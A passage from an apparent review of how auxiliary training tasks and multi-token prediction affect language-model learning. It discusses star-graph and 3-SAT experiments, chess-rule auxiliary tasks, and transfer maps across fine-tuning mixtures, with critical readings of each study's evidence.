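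The proof of the positive result assumes that layer 1 is trained on the second target alone and then frozen before layer 2 is trained, whereas real multi-token training trains both layers on all targets at once. The resulting circuit also fails on the easy part of the puzzle, because after outputting 6 it would output 6 again instead of 0. Training can get stuck at this circuit because the gradient almost vanishes, even though the loss on the last node is large. The proof also doesn't explain the success on five-node paths, where the second target at the difficult step is the third node of the path rather than the end.

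A larger experiment by Huang and colleagues is better evidence that the mechanism isn't limited to the simplified model. They trained an ordinary transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters on star graphs with five paths. With next-token training, it reached 97% accuracy on the training set and 20% on the test set, which is again chance. When predicting the first move, it attended mainly to the start node. With three-token prediction, it reached 100% on both sets and attended strongly to the end node, mostly in layers 3 and 4. The prompt put the start node before the end node, so the success doesn't depend on the different layout that makes the two-layer proof work.

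### Countdown and satisfiability

Huang and colleagues also tested two puzzles that require the model to plan before it writes the first token. In Countdown, the model uses arithmetic on given numbers to reach a target number. In 3-SAT, it assigns true or false to variables so that every clause of a logical formula holds. The formulas had seven variables and 45 clauses.

| Tokens predicted | Countdown | 3-SAT |
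|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 28.2% |
| 3 | 63.2% | 69.5% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 63.1% |
| 5 | 62.8% | 82.8% |
| 6 | 63.2% | 82.0% |
| 7 | 64.9% | 87.5% |

The improvement on 3-SAT is very large, possibly because each variable constrains the others, so the later values provide a lot of information about which first value is right. On Countdown the gain is at most 4.7 points, and the scores are each model's best during training. Neither experiment examined the networks' internal steps, so it is unclear whether the models also solve these puzzles backwards.

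### Ordinary text and smaller models

In ordinary text, a later token is less often a missing step towards the next one. *Pre-Training Curriculum for Multi-Token Prediction in Language Models* (Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2025) trained models with 1.3 and 3 billion parameters on about 1.7 billion tokens and measured how well the first head predicted new text. All the models split text into words and word fragments. The table gives the loss in bits per byte, where lower is better.

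| Tokens predicted | 1.3 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 1.12 |

This is negative transfer on the next-token task at both sizes. Starting with predicting four tokens and gradually reducing the number to one recovered most of the lost performance but didn't beat ordinary training. For models that read single bytes, the same schedule did slightly better than ordinary training, perhaps because the next few bytes are easier to predict than the next few words. Peng, Gigant and Quesnelle (2026), in *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition*, likewise describe the benefit for smaller models as limited, and add that engineers have to tune the number of tokens.

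Model size can't be the only cause, because the network that gained 77 points on 3-SAT had just 5.3 million parameters. The relation between the tokens seems to matter as well.

Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, identifies a more specific problem. Let $p$ be the second head's probabilities for the token two places ahead, and $y$ the actual token, written as a list with a single 1. Let $q$ be the first head's probabilities for the same token one position later, when the model can see the token in between. The gradient of the second head's loss with respect to its scores then splits exactly:

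$$p-y = (p-q)+(q-y)$$

The first part moves the second head's prediction closer to the model's own better-informed prediction. The second part is mostly noise, because the actual token is only one of many that could have followed. Teoh finds that this part interferes more with learning as models grow. Removing it improved next-token prediction over standard multi-token training at every size from 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

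So extra targets don't always give a cleaner gradient. The star graph is a favourable case because the end node is fixed and visible in the prompt. Teoh's change would probably preserve the benefit there, since a next-token model easily learns to predict the end node when given the preceding node.

Extra targets can also teach steps that don't exist. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a small linear model on two routes, A→C→E and B→D→E. When trained to predict two tokens ahead, the model also strengthened the step A→D, which never occurred in the data. The second target from A is E, and because both C and D lead to E, the gradient strengthens the steps from A to both. With next-token training, the model learned only the steps it had seen. Zhong and colleagues reduce these false steps by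 also training the model's predicted internal states to match the states it later reaches.

### Auxiliary tasks from the rules of chess

In *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026) choose auxiliary tasks by hand from the rules of chess. The end task is to find the best move in a position, as judged by the chess program Stockfish. One auxiliary task is to write out the board after a given move, and the other is to name a legal move. A player needs both skills to compare possible continuations.

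How well a model performs an auxiliary task can depend on the notation. FEN writes a chess position as one line of letters and digits, while an ASCII diagram shows it as an eight-by-eight grid. Before any chess training, Qwen3-8B scored 47.4% at predicting the next board from diagrams and 3.9% from FEN. Kim and colleagues therefore propose writing the auxiliary tasks in the notation that the model handles best.

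They trained three models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on 100,000 best-move examples, with and without 200,000 auxiliary examples. When training and testing used the same notation, the auxiliary tasks raised accuracy in all six comparisons, by 1.1 to 2.4 points. The results for the 14-billion-parameter model with diagrams show how this compares with collecting more end-task data:

| Best-move examples | Auxiliary examples | Accuracy |
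|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0 | 20.6% |
| 200,000 | 0 | 21.4% |
| 300,000 | 0 | 22.2% |
| 100,000 | 200,000 | 22.6% |

The difference between the last two rows is within the sampling error of 5,000 test positions, so an auxiliary example helped about as much as a best-move example. But tasks that only manipulated the text of the board or counted pieces gave smaller and less consistent gains, and the two rule-based tasks worked better together than either did alone. This fits the idea of joint coverage, but Kim and colleagues didn't measure whether the models made fewer mistakes at the corresponding steps of their reasoning.

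The auxiliary tasks didn't always help when models were tested in a different notation from the one used in training. Adding auxiliary tasks in FEN cut the smallest model's accuracy on diagrams from 15.2% to 7.7%. Models trained with auxiliary tasks on diagrams transferred better to FEN.

Kim and colleagues also asked whether a model could learn the steps separately and combine them later. They switched the task from predicting best moves to predicting the next board in FEN. Qwen3-8B scored 61.3% when it worked only in FEN, and 91.2% when its training examples converted the FEN to a diagram, made the move there and converted the result back. The table gives its accuracy on this full sequence after other kinds of training.

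| Training | Exact boards |
|---|---|
| The full route | 91.2% |
| The three steps as separate tasks | 0.3% |
| Next-board prediction in each notation | 1.6% |
| The same, with examples of the full route | 91.7% |
| The same, with the full route and both conversions | 93.9% |

The model trained on three separate skills got only 64% of the board's rows right. Copying the board from before the move would have got at least 75% right, since a move changes at most two of the eight rows. Training on every step was therefore not enough, and the model must also learn to combine the steps.

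This comparison doesn't quite test joint training, though Kim and colleagues take it as support. Joint training always includes the end task, but the model with separate skills was never trained on an example of the full task. The last two rows are closer to a test. When the training data already included the full route, adding the conversions as auxiliary tasks gained another 2.2 points, though it also added 100,000 examples.

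### Identifying the steps in advance

Researchers know the rules of star graphs and chess and can work out which steps a solution needs, but they usually can't do this for ordinary language tasks. For example, a person classifying the reason for a citation might check whether the sentence describes the author's own work, then whether the cited paper supplied a tool or a point of comparison. A network might instead classify the citation from a few telltale words without these steps, in which case teaching the steps through an auxiliary task would not supply anything it was missing.

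Even in arithmetic, better performance on the end task doesn't show which step, if any, the auxiliary task supplied. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (2025) found that addition modulo a fixed number was the hardest operation for small transformers to learn alone, but became easier alongside other operations, such as taking a maximum. The other operations may have supplied a step, or they may only have helped the models represent numbers better, which the theories of shared features would also predict.

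To distinguish the two, an experimenter would have to measure accuracy at each proposed step before and after adding the auxiliary task. If the task supplies a missing step, accuracy should first improve at that step, and extra examples of steps the model already performs well should help little. To run this test on a language task, the experimenter needs a list of its steps, and a mistaken list could make a useful auxiliary task look irrelevant.

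## Tests of the theories in fine-tuned language models

Experimenters can measure transfer directly, even when they cannot list the steps of a task, by training a model on each of many mixtures of auxiliary tasks and scoring the results on the end task. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, did this in 751 fine-tuning runs on Mistral-24B and five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Their results bear on two common rules: use as many auxiliary tasks as possible, and use those most similar to the end task.

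All the text came from 110 papers on motor control and its disorders, with the oldest 88 used for training and the newest 22 for testing. GPT-5-mini turned passages into eight types of task: filling in a blank, answering multiple-choice questions with one right answer, answering multiple-choice questions with several, matching terms to definitions, writing definitions, explaining causes, answering multi-hop questions (which require combining two pieces of evidence) and critiquing a study's methods. Earlier experiments had mostly compared separate datasets, which differ in content as well as in type of task.

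In the main experiments, each run trained on 6,000 examples, divided equally among one to seven auxiliary tasks, with none from the end task. The runs used LoRA, which freezes the pre-trained weights and trains a small number of added ones.

### The transfer map

For each end task $T$, Siboni and Rostami fit a linear regression to the accuracy $y_T(M)$ that a model reaches after training on the set of auxiliary tasks $M$:

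$$y_T(M) = \mu_T + \sum_S \beta_{S\to T}\, z_S + \varepsilon$$

Here $z_S$ is 1 if task $S$ is in the mixture and 0 if it isn't. The coefficient $\beta_{S\to T}$ is the predicted change in accuracy on end task $T$ from adding $S$ while keeping the total number of examples fixed. For example, adding a third task to a mixture of two cuts the first two from 3,000 examples each to 2,000. Siboni and Rostami then subtract the average coefficient for $T$ from each coefficient, so each entry in the resulting transfer map is the predicted change in accuracy when $S$ replaces an average auxiliary task.

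The table gives the entries that involve multi-hop questions on Qwen3-32B, in percentage points.

| Other task | Its effect on multi-hop questions | Effect of multi-hop questions on it |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | +5.3 | −1.2 |
| Causal explanations | +2.6 | +10.7 |
| Filling in a blank | +1.3 | +0.5 |
| Term matching | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Multiple choice, one answer | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Multiple choice, several answers | −0.1 | +0.7 |
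| Critiques | −9.7 | −3.9 |

Training on definitions improves performance on multi-hop questions (95% interval 3.6 to 6.8), but training on multi-hop questions worsens performance on definitions (−1.7 to −0.8). Of the 28 pairs of tasks, three on Qwen3-32B and four on Mistral-24B have effects with opposite signs in the two directions and intervals that both exclude zero.

On Qwen3-32B, the effects in the two directions differ reliably in 14 of the 28 task pairs, compared with the one or two expected by chance. Some of these differences may arise only because one task's score responds more to training than the other's. Accuracy on definitions, for instance, hardly changes with the training mixture. It is harder to explain pairs whose two effects have opposite signs this way.

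Some of the signs depend on subtracting the average coefficient. The subtraction makes the first column of effects add up to zero, so some entries would be negative even if every task helped. This barely matters for multi-hop questions, where the average coefficient is only −0.2. For causal explanations the average is +2.4, so the entry of −2.4 for critiques corresponds to a raw coefficient of about zero. Critiques and causal explanations, one of the three opposite-sign pairs on Qwen3-32B, therefore have a negative entry only because of the subtraction. The other two pairs have opposite signs even without it.

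A squared distance between tasks, like the one in the linear-regression analysis, is the same in both directions, so distance alone cannot predict that transfer will help in one direction and hurt in the other. This result does not rule out variance reduction, whose predictions also depend on how noisy each task's labels are. Variance reduction also concerns errors that come from having few end-task labels, and these runs used no end-task labels. Transfer exponents can differ by direction, but the experiment did not estimate them.

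Training on critiques hurts performance on multi-hop questions, and not only by taking examples away from more helpful tasks. A model tuned on the six tasks other than critiques and multi-hop questions scored 32.1% on multi-hop questions. Adding critiques as a seventh task lowered the score to 22.0%, close to the untuned model's 20%, although it only reduced the other six tasks from 1,000 examples each to about 857. Siboni and Rostami leave open what makes a task harmful in this way. Answer length doesn't explain it, since the reference answers average 37 words for critiques and 32 for definitions, the most helpful task.

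Siboni and Rostami also used the map to predict the results of new mixtures. For eight combinations of model, corpus and end task, they recorded in advance how much the mixture chosen using the map would gain over training on all seven tasks. Their predictions were off by 2.3 points on average, whereas predicting no difference would have been off by 6.2 points. On Qwen3-32B, the chosen mixtures raised accuracy from 22% to 34% on multi-hop questions and from 8% to 16% on critiques.

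The maps for the four smaller Qwen3 models correlated at 0.76 to 0.92 with the map for Qwen3-32B, and mixtures chosen with the 32B map beat the seven-task mixture in 11 of 12 tests on the smaller models. In Wu and colleagues' analysis of linear networks, transfer disappears once the shared body is wide enough, but these models showed no such loss of transfer over a 53-fold range of size. However, every run used LoRA matrices of the same rank, which may have limited how much of the larger models' capacity training could use.

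The map changed more when the corpus changed. The map for a set of cancer-immunotherapy abstracts had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.28 with the two motor-control maps. The cancer-immunotherapy corpus also had much smaller training sets and about a tenth as many test items, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of subject matter.

### More tasks or a better average task

Siboni and Rostami tested how well the regression predicts accuracy for mixtures left out of the fit. On Qwen3-32B, the choice of tasks in the mixture explained 77% of the variation in accuracy within an end task, and the number of tasks alone explained 11%. On Mistral-24B, the figures were 75% and 0.3%.

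It might seem natural to put both in one regression and ask whether the number of tasks has an effect of its own. Siboni and Rostami's lemma shows that no amount of data could answer this if every task may have its own effect. The number of tasks $d$ is the sum of the indicators $z_S$, so for any constant $c$

$$\sum_S \beta_S z_S + \gamma d = \sum_S (\beta_S + c)\, z_S + (\gamma - c)\, d$$

Suppose accuracy rises by one point with every task added. This could be because each task contributes one point itself, or because the tasks contribute nothing themselves but each addition brings a one-point bonus for variety. Both explanations predict the same accuracy for every mixture.

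The second part of the lemma concerns the slope of a regression on $d$ alone, which is a weighted average of the individual coefficients, and a simple average if every task appears equally often at every mixture size. Suppose six tasks each add 3 points and a seventh subtracts 10. The simple average is about +1.1, so an engineer would see accuracy rise with the number of tasks and might include all seven, even though leaving out the seventh would raise accuracy by 10 points.

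The measured slopes mostly followed the lemma's prediction. Across 12 combinations of model, corpus and end task, they correlated at 0.90 with the average coefficients. They don't match exactly because the mixtures weren't perfectly balanced. On definitions, the slope was slightly negative in both motor-control conditions, so adding tasks made the models a little worse.

The same ambiguity affects other experiments. *Empirical Analysis of Task Mixture Effects in Small-scale Instruction Tuning* (Jung and Jung, 2026) compared 51 mixtures of five tasks, such as programming and creative writing. Mixtures of one or two tasks worked best with small data sets, and mixtures of three worked best with larger ones. Siboni and Rostami point out that this trend could equally occur because the effect of the average task changes with the amount of data.

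Theories of shared representations predict a benefit only from covering the features that the end task needs, not from the number of tasks as such. The regression results also indicate that the choice of tasks matters, but the regression doesn't measure features or coverage.

The theory of missing steps also predicts that two tasks that each teach half of a necessary series of steps will help far more together than the sum of their separate effects. Adding a term for every pair of tasks raised the explained variation from 77% to 84% on Qwen3-32B and from 75% to 85% on Mistral-24B, but lowered it from 56% to 52% on the second corpus. This suggests that the tasks do interact, but most of the predictable benefit is additive, and there is little sign of tasks that help only in combination.

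### Does similarity predict benefit?

To test the similarity rule, Siboni and Rostami chose the auxiliary tasks whose questions and answers had embeddings closest on average to those of the end task. On multi-hop questions and critiques, these mixtures scored 3.1 to 9.7 points lower than the map's mixtures of the same number of tasks, across Qwen3-32B and Mistral-24B. On causal explanations, the two methods' mixtures scored within 1.4 points of each other.

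When critiques were the end task, the similarity rule chose multi-hop questions, the most harmful auxiliary task. When multi-hop questions were the end task on Mistral-24B, it avoided critiques but also left out definitions, which would have helped most. An alternative, ranking tasks by the end-task score each produced when trained alone, stayed within 2.7 points of the map in all six motor-control comparisons. The similarity rule therefore seems to have failed because it didn't measure how much each task helped, though each comparison used only one run per mixture.

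In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with separate datasets. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B with LoRA on 10,000 examples from one dataset at a time and tested each resulting model on ten datasets. The table shows some of the scores, in percent.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 9.8 | 19.2 |
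| Arithmetic with large numbers | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 9.8 | 13.4 |
| Flipkart shop reviews | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 9.8 | 14.6 |
| Mathematics | Programming | 21.6 | 20.5 |
| Film reviews | Flipkart shop reviews | 63.6 | 85.6 |
| Toxic and harmless text | Flipkart shop reviews | 63.6 | 83.9 |
| Amazon product reviews | Flipkart shop reviews | 63.6 | 40.0 |

Training on programming improved the model's mathematics more than training on arithmetic did, but training on mathematics did not improve its programming. Training on Amazon reviews made the model much worse at classifying Flipkart reviews, while training it to detect toxic text made it better. Krishna and colleagues attribute such results to less visible properties of the training data, such as the length of the answers and the balance between classes. But they support this with selected examples and do not report a correlation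 between similarity and transfer across all the task pairs.

Many of these gains may have little to do with skill at the end task. The untuned model was given no examples. When Krishna and colleagues put a few examples in the prompt of a smaller Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, it scored 91.0% on Flipkart reviews and 14.1% on school mathematics. The larger model's low starting scores therefore probably came in part from answers in the wrong form, which fine-tuning on an unrelated task could fix.

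A model could also score far better on the Flipkart reviews by learning to answer "positive" more often, without getting better at telling positive reviews from negative ones, because about 81% of the reviews are positive. Theories that give each task its own head don't account for this effect, because such a habit carries over between tasks through a shared output layer.

Krishna and colleagues found that training on Amazon reviews with deliberately wrong labels gave about the same scores on other tasks as training with the right ones. In that comparison, the model trained on the right labels scored below the untuned model on all three test sets. There was no benefit for the wrong labels to remove, so the result does not contradict Caruana's experiment, in which shuffling the auxiliary labels removed the whole benefit.

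Similarity does seem to help when the tasks are nearly the same. Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025), in *Donors and Recipients*, fine-tuned nine models on one benchmark in one language at a time, using four benchmarks in 11 languages. Scores on the same benchmark in other languages rose by 1.25 points on average, though 7.1% fell by a point or more. Scores on other benchmarks in the same language rose by 0.81 points on average, and 11.4% fell by a point or more.

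Dymkiewicz and colleagues also found that transfer between benchmarks was strongly asymmetric. Fine-tuning on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, improved performance on the other benchmarks most, but performance on TruthfulQA was the most vulnerable to harm from fine-tuning on the others.

Two studies of models that process both images and text suggest which kinds of similarity matter. In *WOVEN* (2026), training datasets that taught the same kind of reasoning tended to help the same benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.32 between their effects. Datasets that only showed the same type of action had effects no more alike than datasets that shared neither (−0.22 against −0.23). *DataProphet* (2026) compared seven families of tasks and found that transfer depended more on the particular dataset than on the type of task. An engineer who chooses auxiliary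 tasks by similarity would therefore need to know which kind of reasoning the end task requires, and even then the choice of dataset might matter more.

### Limits of the transfer map

Siboni and Rostami's experiments leave several of the theories untested because the model never trains on the end task. The experiments therefore have no gap between training and test error on that task to reduce, no joint loss that includes it, and no later fine-tuning in which the model could reuse features. Some of the harm from critiques might disappear once the model was trained on a few hundred labelled multi-hop questions.

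Because the total number of examples is fixed, adding tasks also reduces the number of examples of each. Each task has about 857 examples in a mixture of seven tasks and 1,500 in a mixture of four. Siboni and Rostami did not vary the number of tasks while keeping the number of examples per task constant. The passages used for the different tasks also overlapped only partly, so a task could have helped because of what its passages covered.

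Scoring is another problem. A program marked an open answer as correct if its sentence embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.85 with those of a reference answer by GPT-5-mini. No person judged the answers. The rule compares whole answers and matches them sentence by sentence, so a change in format can alter the score.

On Mistral-24B, 94% of the critiques had more than one sentence after training on all seven tasks, but only 0.2% did after training on the map's mixture. The map's 8.6-point advantage disappeared when only single-sentence answers were compared, though the seven-task model had hardly any of those. The two largest gains, both on multi-hop questions, were still 11.4 and 13.2 points among single-sentence answers. The larger one fell to 4.8 points when Siboni and Rostami scored answers only by matching sentences, so its direction is more certain than its size.

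The regression also leaves out the order of training, which can affect performance. Siboni and Rostami trained Qwen3-4B on the same definitions and critiques in two blocks, and it scored 9.6 points higher on multi-hop questions when the definitions came last than when the critiques did. A theory based only on the minimum of the total loss cannot explain this difference, because the examples and their weights are the same in both orders. The difference grew to 15.1 points with a constant learning rate, probably because the second block then had more influence on the model's final weights. The map's prediction about order held for this pair of tasks at three model sizes, but for none of the other four pairs in the main test.

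### Overlap between the parts that two tasks use

Theories of shared features suggest that training on one task could help another if both rely on the same parts of a network. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, report the opposite for tasks of different types. They fully fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment, question answering and English-to-French translation, with two datasets for each task.

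To find which connections in the network mattered for each task, they hid the informative words in the input and estimated how much each connection contributed to the change in the output. They kept the top 400 for each task. Disrupting these reduced performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random connections, so the method does find connections that matter.

Li and colleagues then compared the overlap between two tasks with the loss on the second after fine-tuning on the first. Across 24 ordered pairs of datasets from different types of task, they reported a positive correlation for all four models, including 0.5 for GPT-2.

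The individual results don't support that pattern. If every reported change is treated as a loss, the correlation between overlap and loss across the 24 pairs is about 0.55 for Qwen2-0.5B, 0.25 for Llama-3.2-1B, −0.06 for GPT-2 and −0.28 for Llama-2-7B. With 24 pairs, only the first is clearly different from zero. In Llama-2-7B, the largest loss (88%) was between two datasets that overlap by 3.5%.

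Overlap also doesn't distinguish pairs of datasets where fine-tuning on one helps the other from pairs where it harms the other. When the two datasets had the same type of task, fine-tuning on one improved the other in 23 of 24 cases. In Qwen2-0.5B, those pairs had overlaps of 34% to 40%, well within the range for pairs of different types.

Li and colleagues also froze the shared components and trained only the rest on the first task. This intervention improved performance on the second task in all nine cases they list, by 2% to 84% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. It is better evidence than the correlation for the claim that changes to shared components cause some of the loss. But freezing any large part of a network limits how much the network can change, and they report no comparison with freezing an equal number of other components.

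The experiment shows that shared components are not enough for one task to help another immediately. It does not test the main theories of feature reuse, because those theories allow the model to train on the end task afterwards. A model that has just learned to translate may respond in French to a question about sentiment and still contain good features for sentiment. Training a new head on those features would show whether they had deteriorated.

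### A small end-task set with general data

*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the setting that most of the theories describe, because its models also train on the end task. The researchers combined 1,000 examples from a specialised domain with 9,000 general examples from a pool of 1.8 million questions with worked reasoning. The table gives average scores over eight medical, financial, legal and psychological tasks.

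| Training data | Llama3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9 | 73.5 |
| 1,000 domain examples | 68.7 | 74.4 |
| The same and 9,000 random general examples | 74.3 | 72.9 |
| The same and 9,000 chosen by embedding similarity | 74.9 | 75.3 |
| The same and 9,000 chosen by similarity of loss gradients | 73.9 | 76.1 |
| The same and 9,000 chosen by NTK-Selector | 76.6 | 78.6 |

Adding random general data improved Llama3-8B by 5.6 points over domain data alone but made Qwen3-8B 1.5 points worse. More than half of Llama3-8B's gain came from a single task about contracts. Fine-tuning on the domain examples alone had lowered its score on that task from 59.9% to 41.1%, and adding the general data raised it to 66.5%. Much of the benefit therefore came from preventing damage that fine-tuning would otherwise have done to the pre-trained model. An analysis of regression from scratch doesn't include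 this effect.

NTK-Selector, the method Wang and colleagues propose, first uses embeddings to narrow the pool to 36,000 examples. For each of these it adds up the model's outputs, takes the gradient of the sum, and keeps the examples whose gradients have the largest average inner product with those of the domain examples. This did best on average for both models, beating domain data alone by 7.9 and 4.2 points. (The headline gains of 8.7 and 5.1 points are relative to the untuned models.)

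Choosing examples by embedding similarity beat random choice by 0.6 points on Llama3-8B and 2.4 on Qwen3-8B. But when Wang and colleagues loosened the first filter so that NTK-Selector could choose from a larger and less similar pool, scores on four tasks stayed about the same or rose slightly.

The results for gradients are also mixed. Selecting by similarity of loss gradients did slightly worse than random choice on Llama3-8B and clearly better on Qwen3-8B. AANG also favours auxiliary tasks whose gradients agree with the end task's, but Mueller and colleagues found that gradient conflict did not reliably predict harm. NTK-Selector's success suggests that some measure of gradient agreement can still help to pick individual examples.

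More auxiliary data helped up to a point. On a financial sentiment task, Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 69.3% to 71.9% when selected general examples were added to 1,000 domain examples to make 5,000 in total. With the same 1,000 domain examples, accuracy reached 73.3% at a total of 10,000 and did not improve further at 20,000.

Wang and colleagues also varied the amount of end-task data, which tests the central prediction of the variance account. For each amount, they added nine general examples for every domain example.

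| Domain examples | Domain data alone | With general data | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54.6% | 68.6% | 14.0 points |
| 2,000 | 70.9% | 74.6% | 3.7 points |

The gain was smaller with more labelled examples, as variance reduction predicts, even though the larger set also came with 20 times as much general data. But other explanations are possible. The untuned model scored 57.2% on this task, so fine-tuning on 100 examples alone had made it worse, and some of the 14-point gain only made up for that loss. The models trained on mixtures also took about ten times as many steps as those trained on the domain data alone. To show that variance fell, an experimenter would have to draw several sets of 100 domain examples, train on each with and without the general data for the same number of steps, and measure how much the predictions vary between sets.
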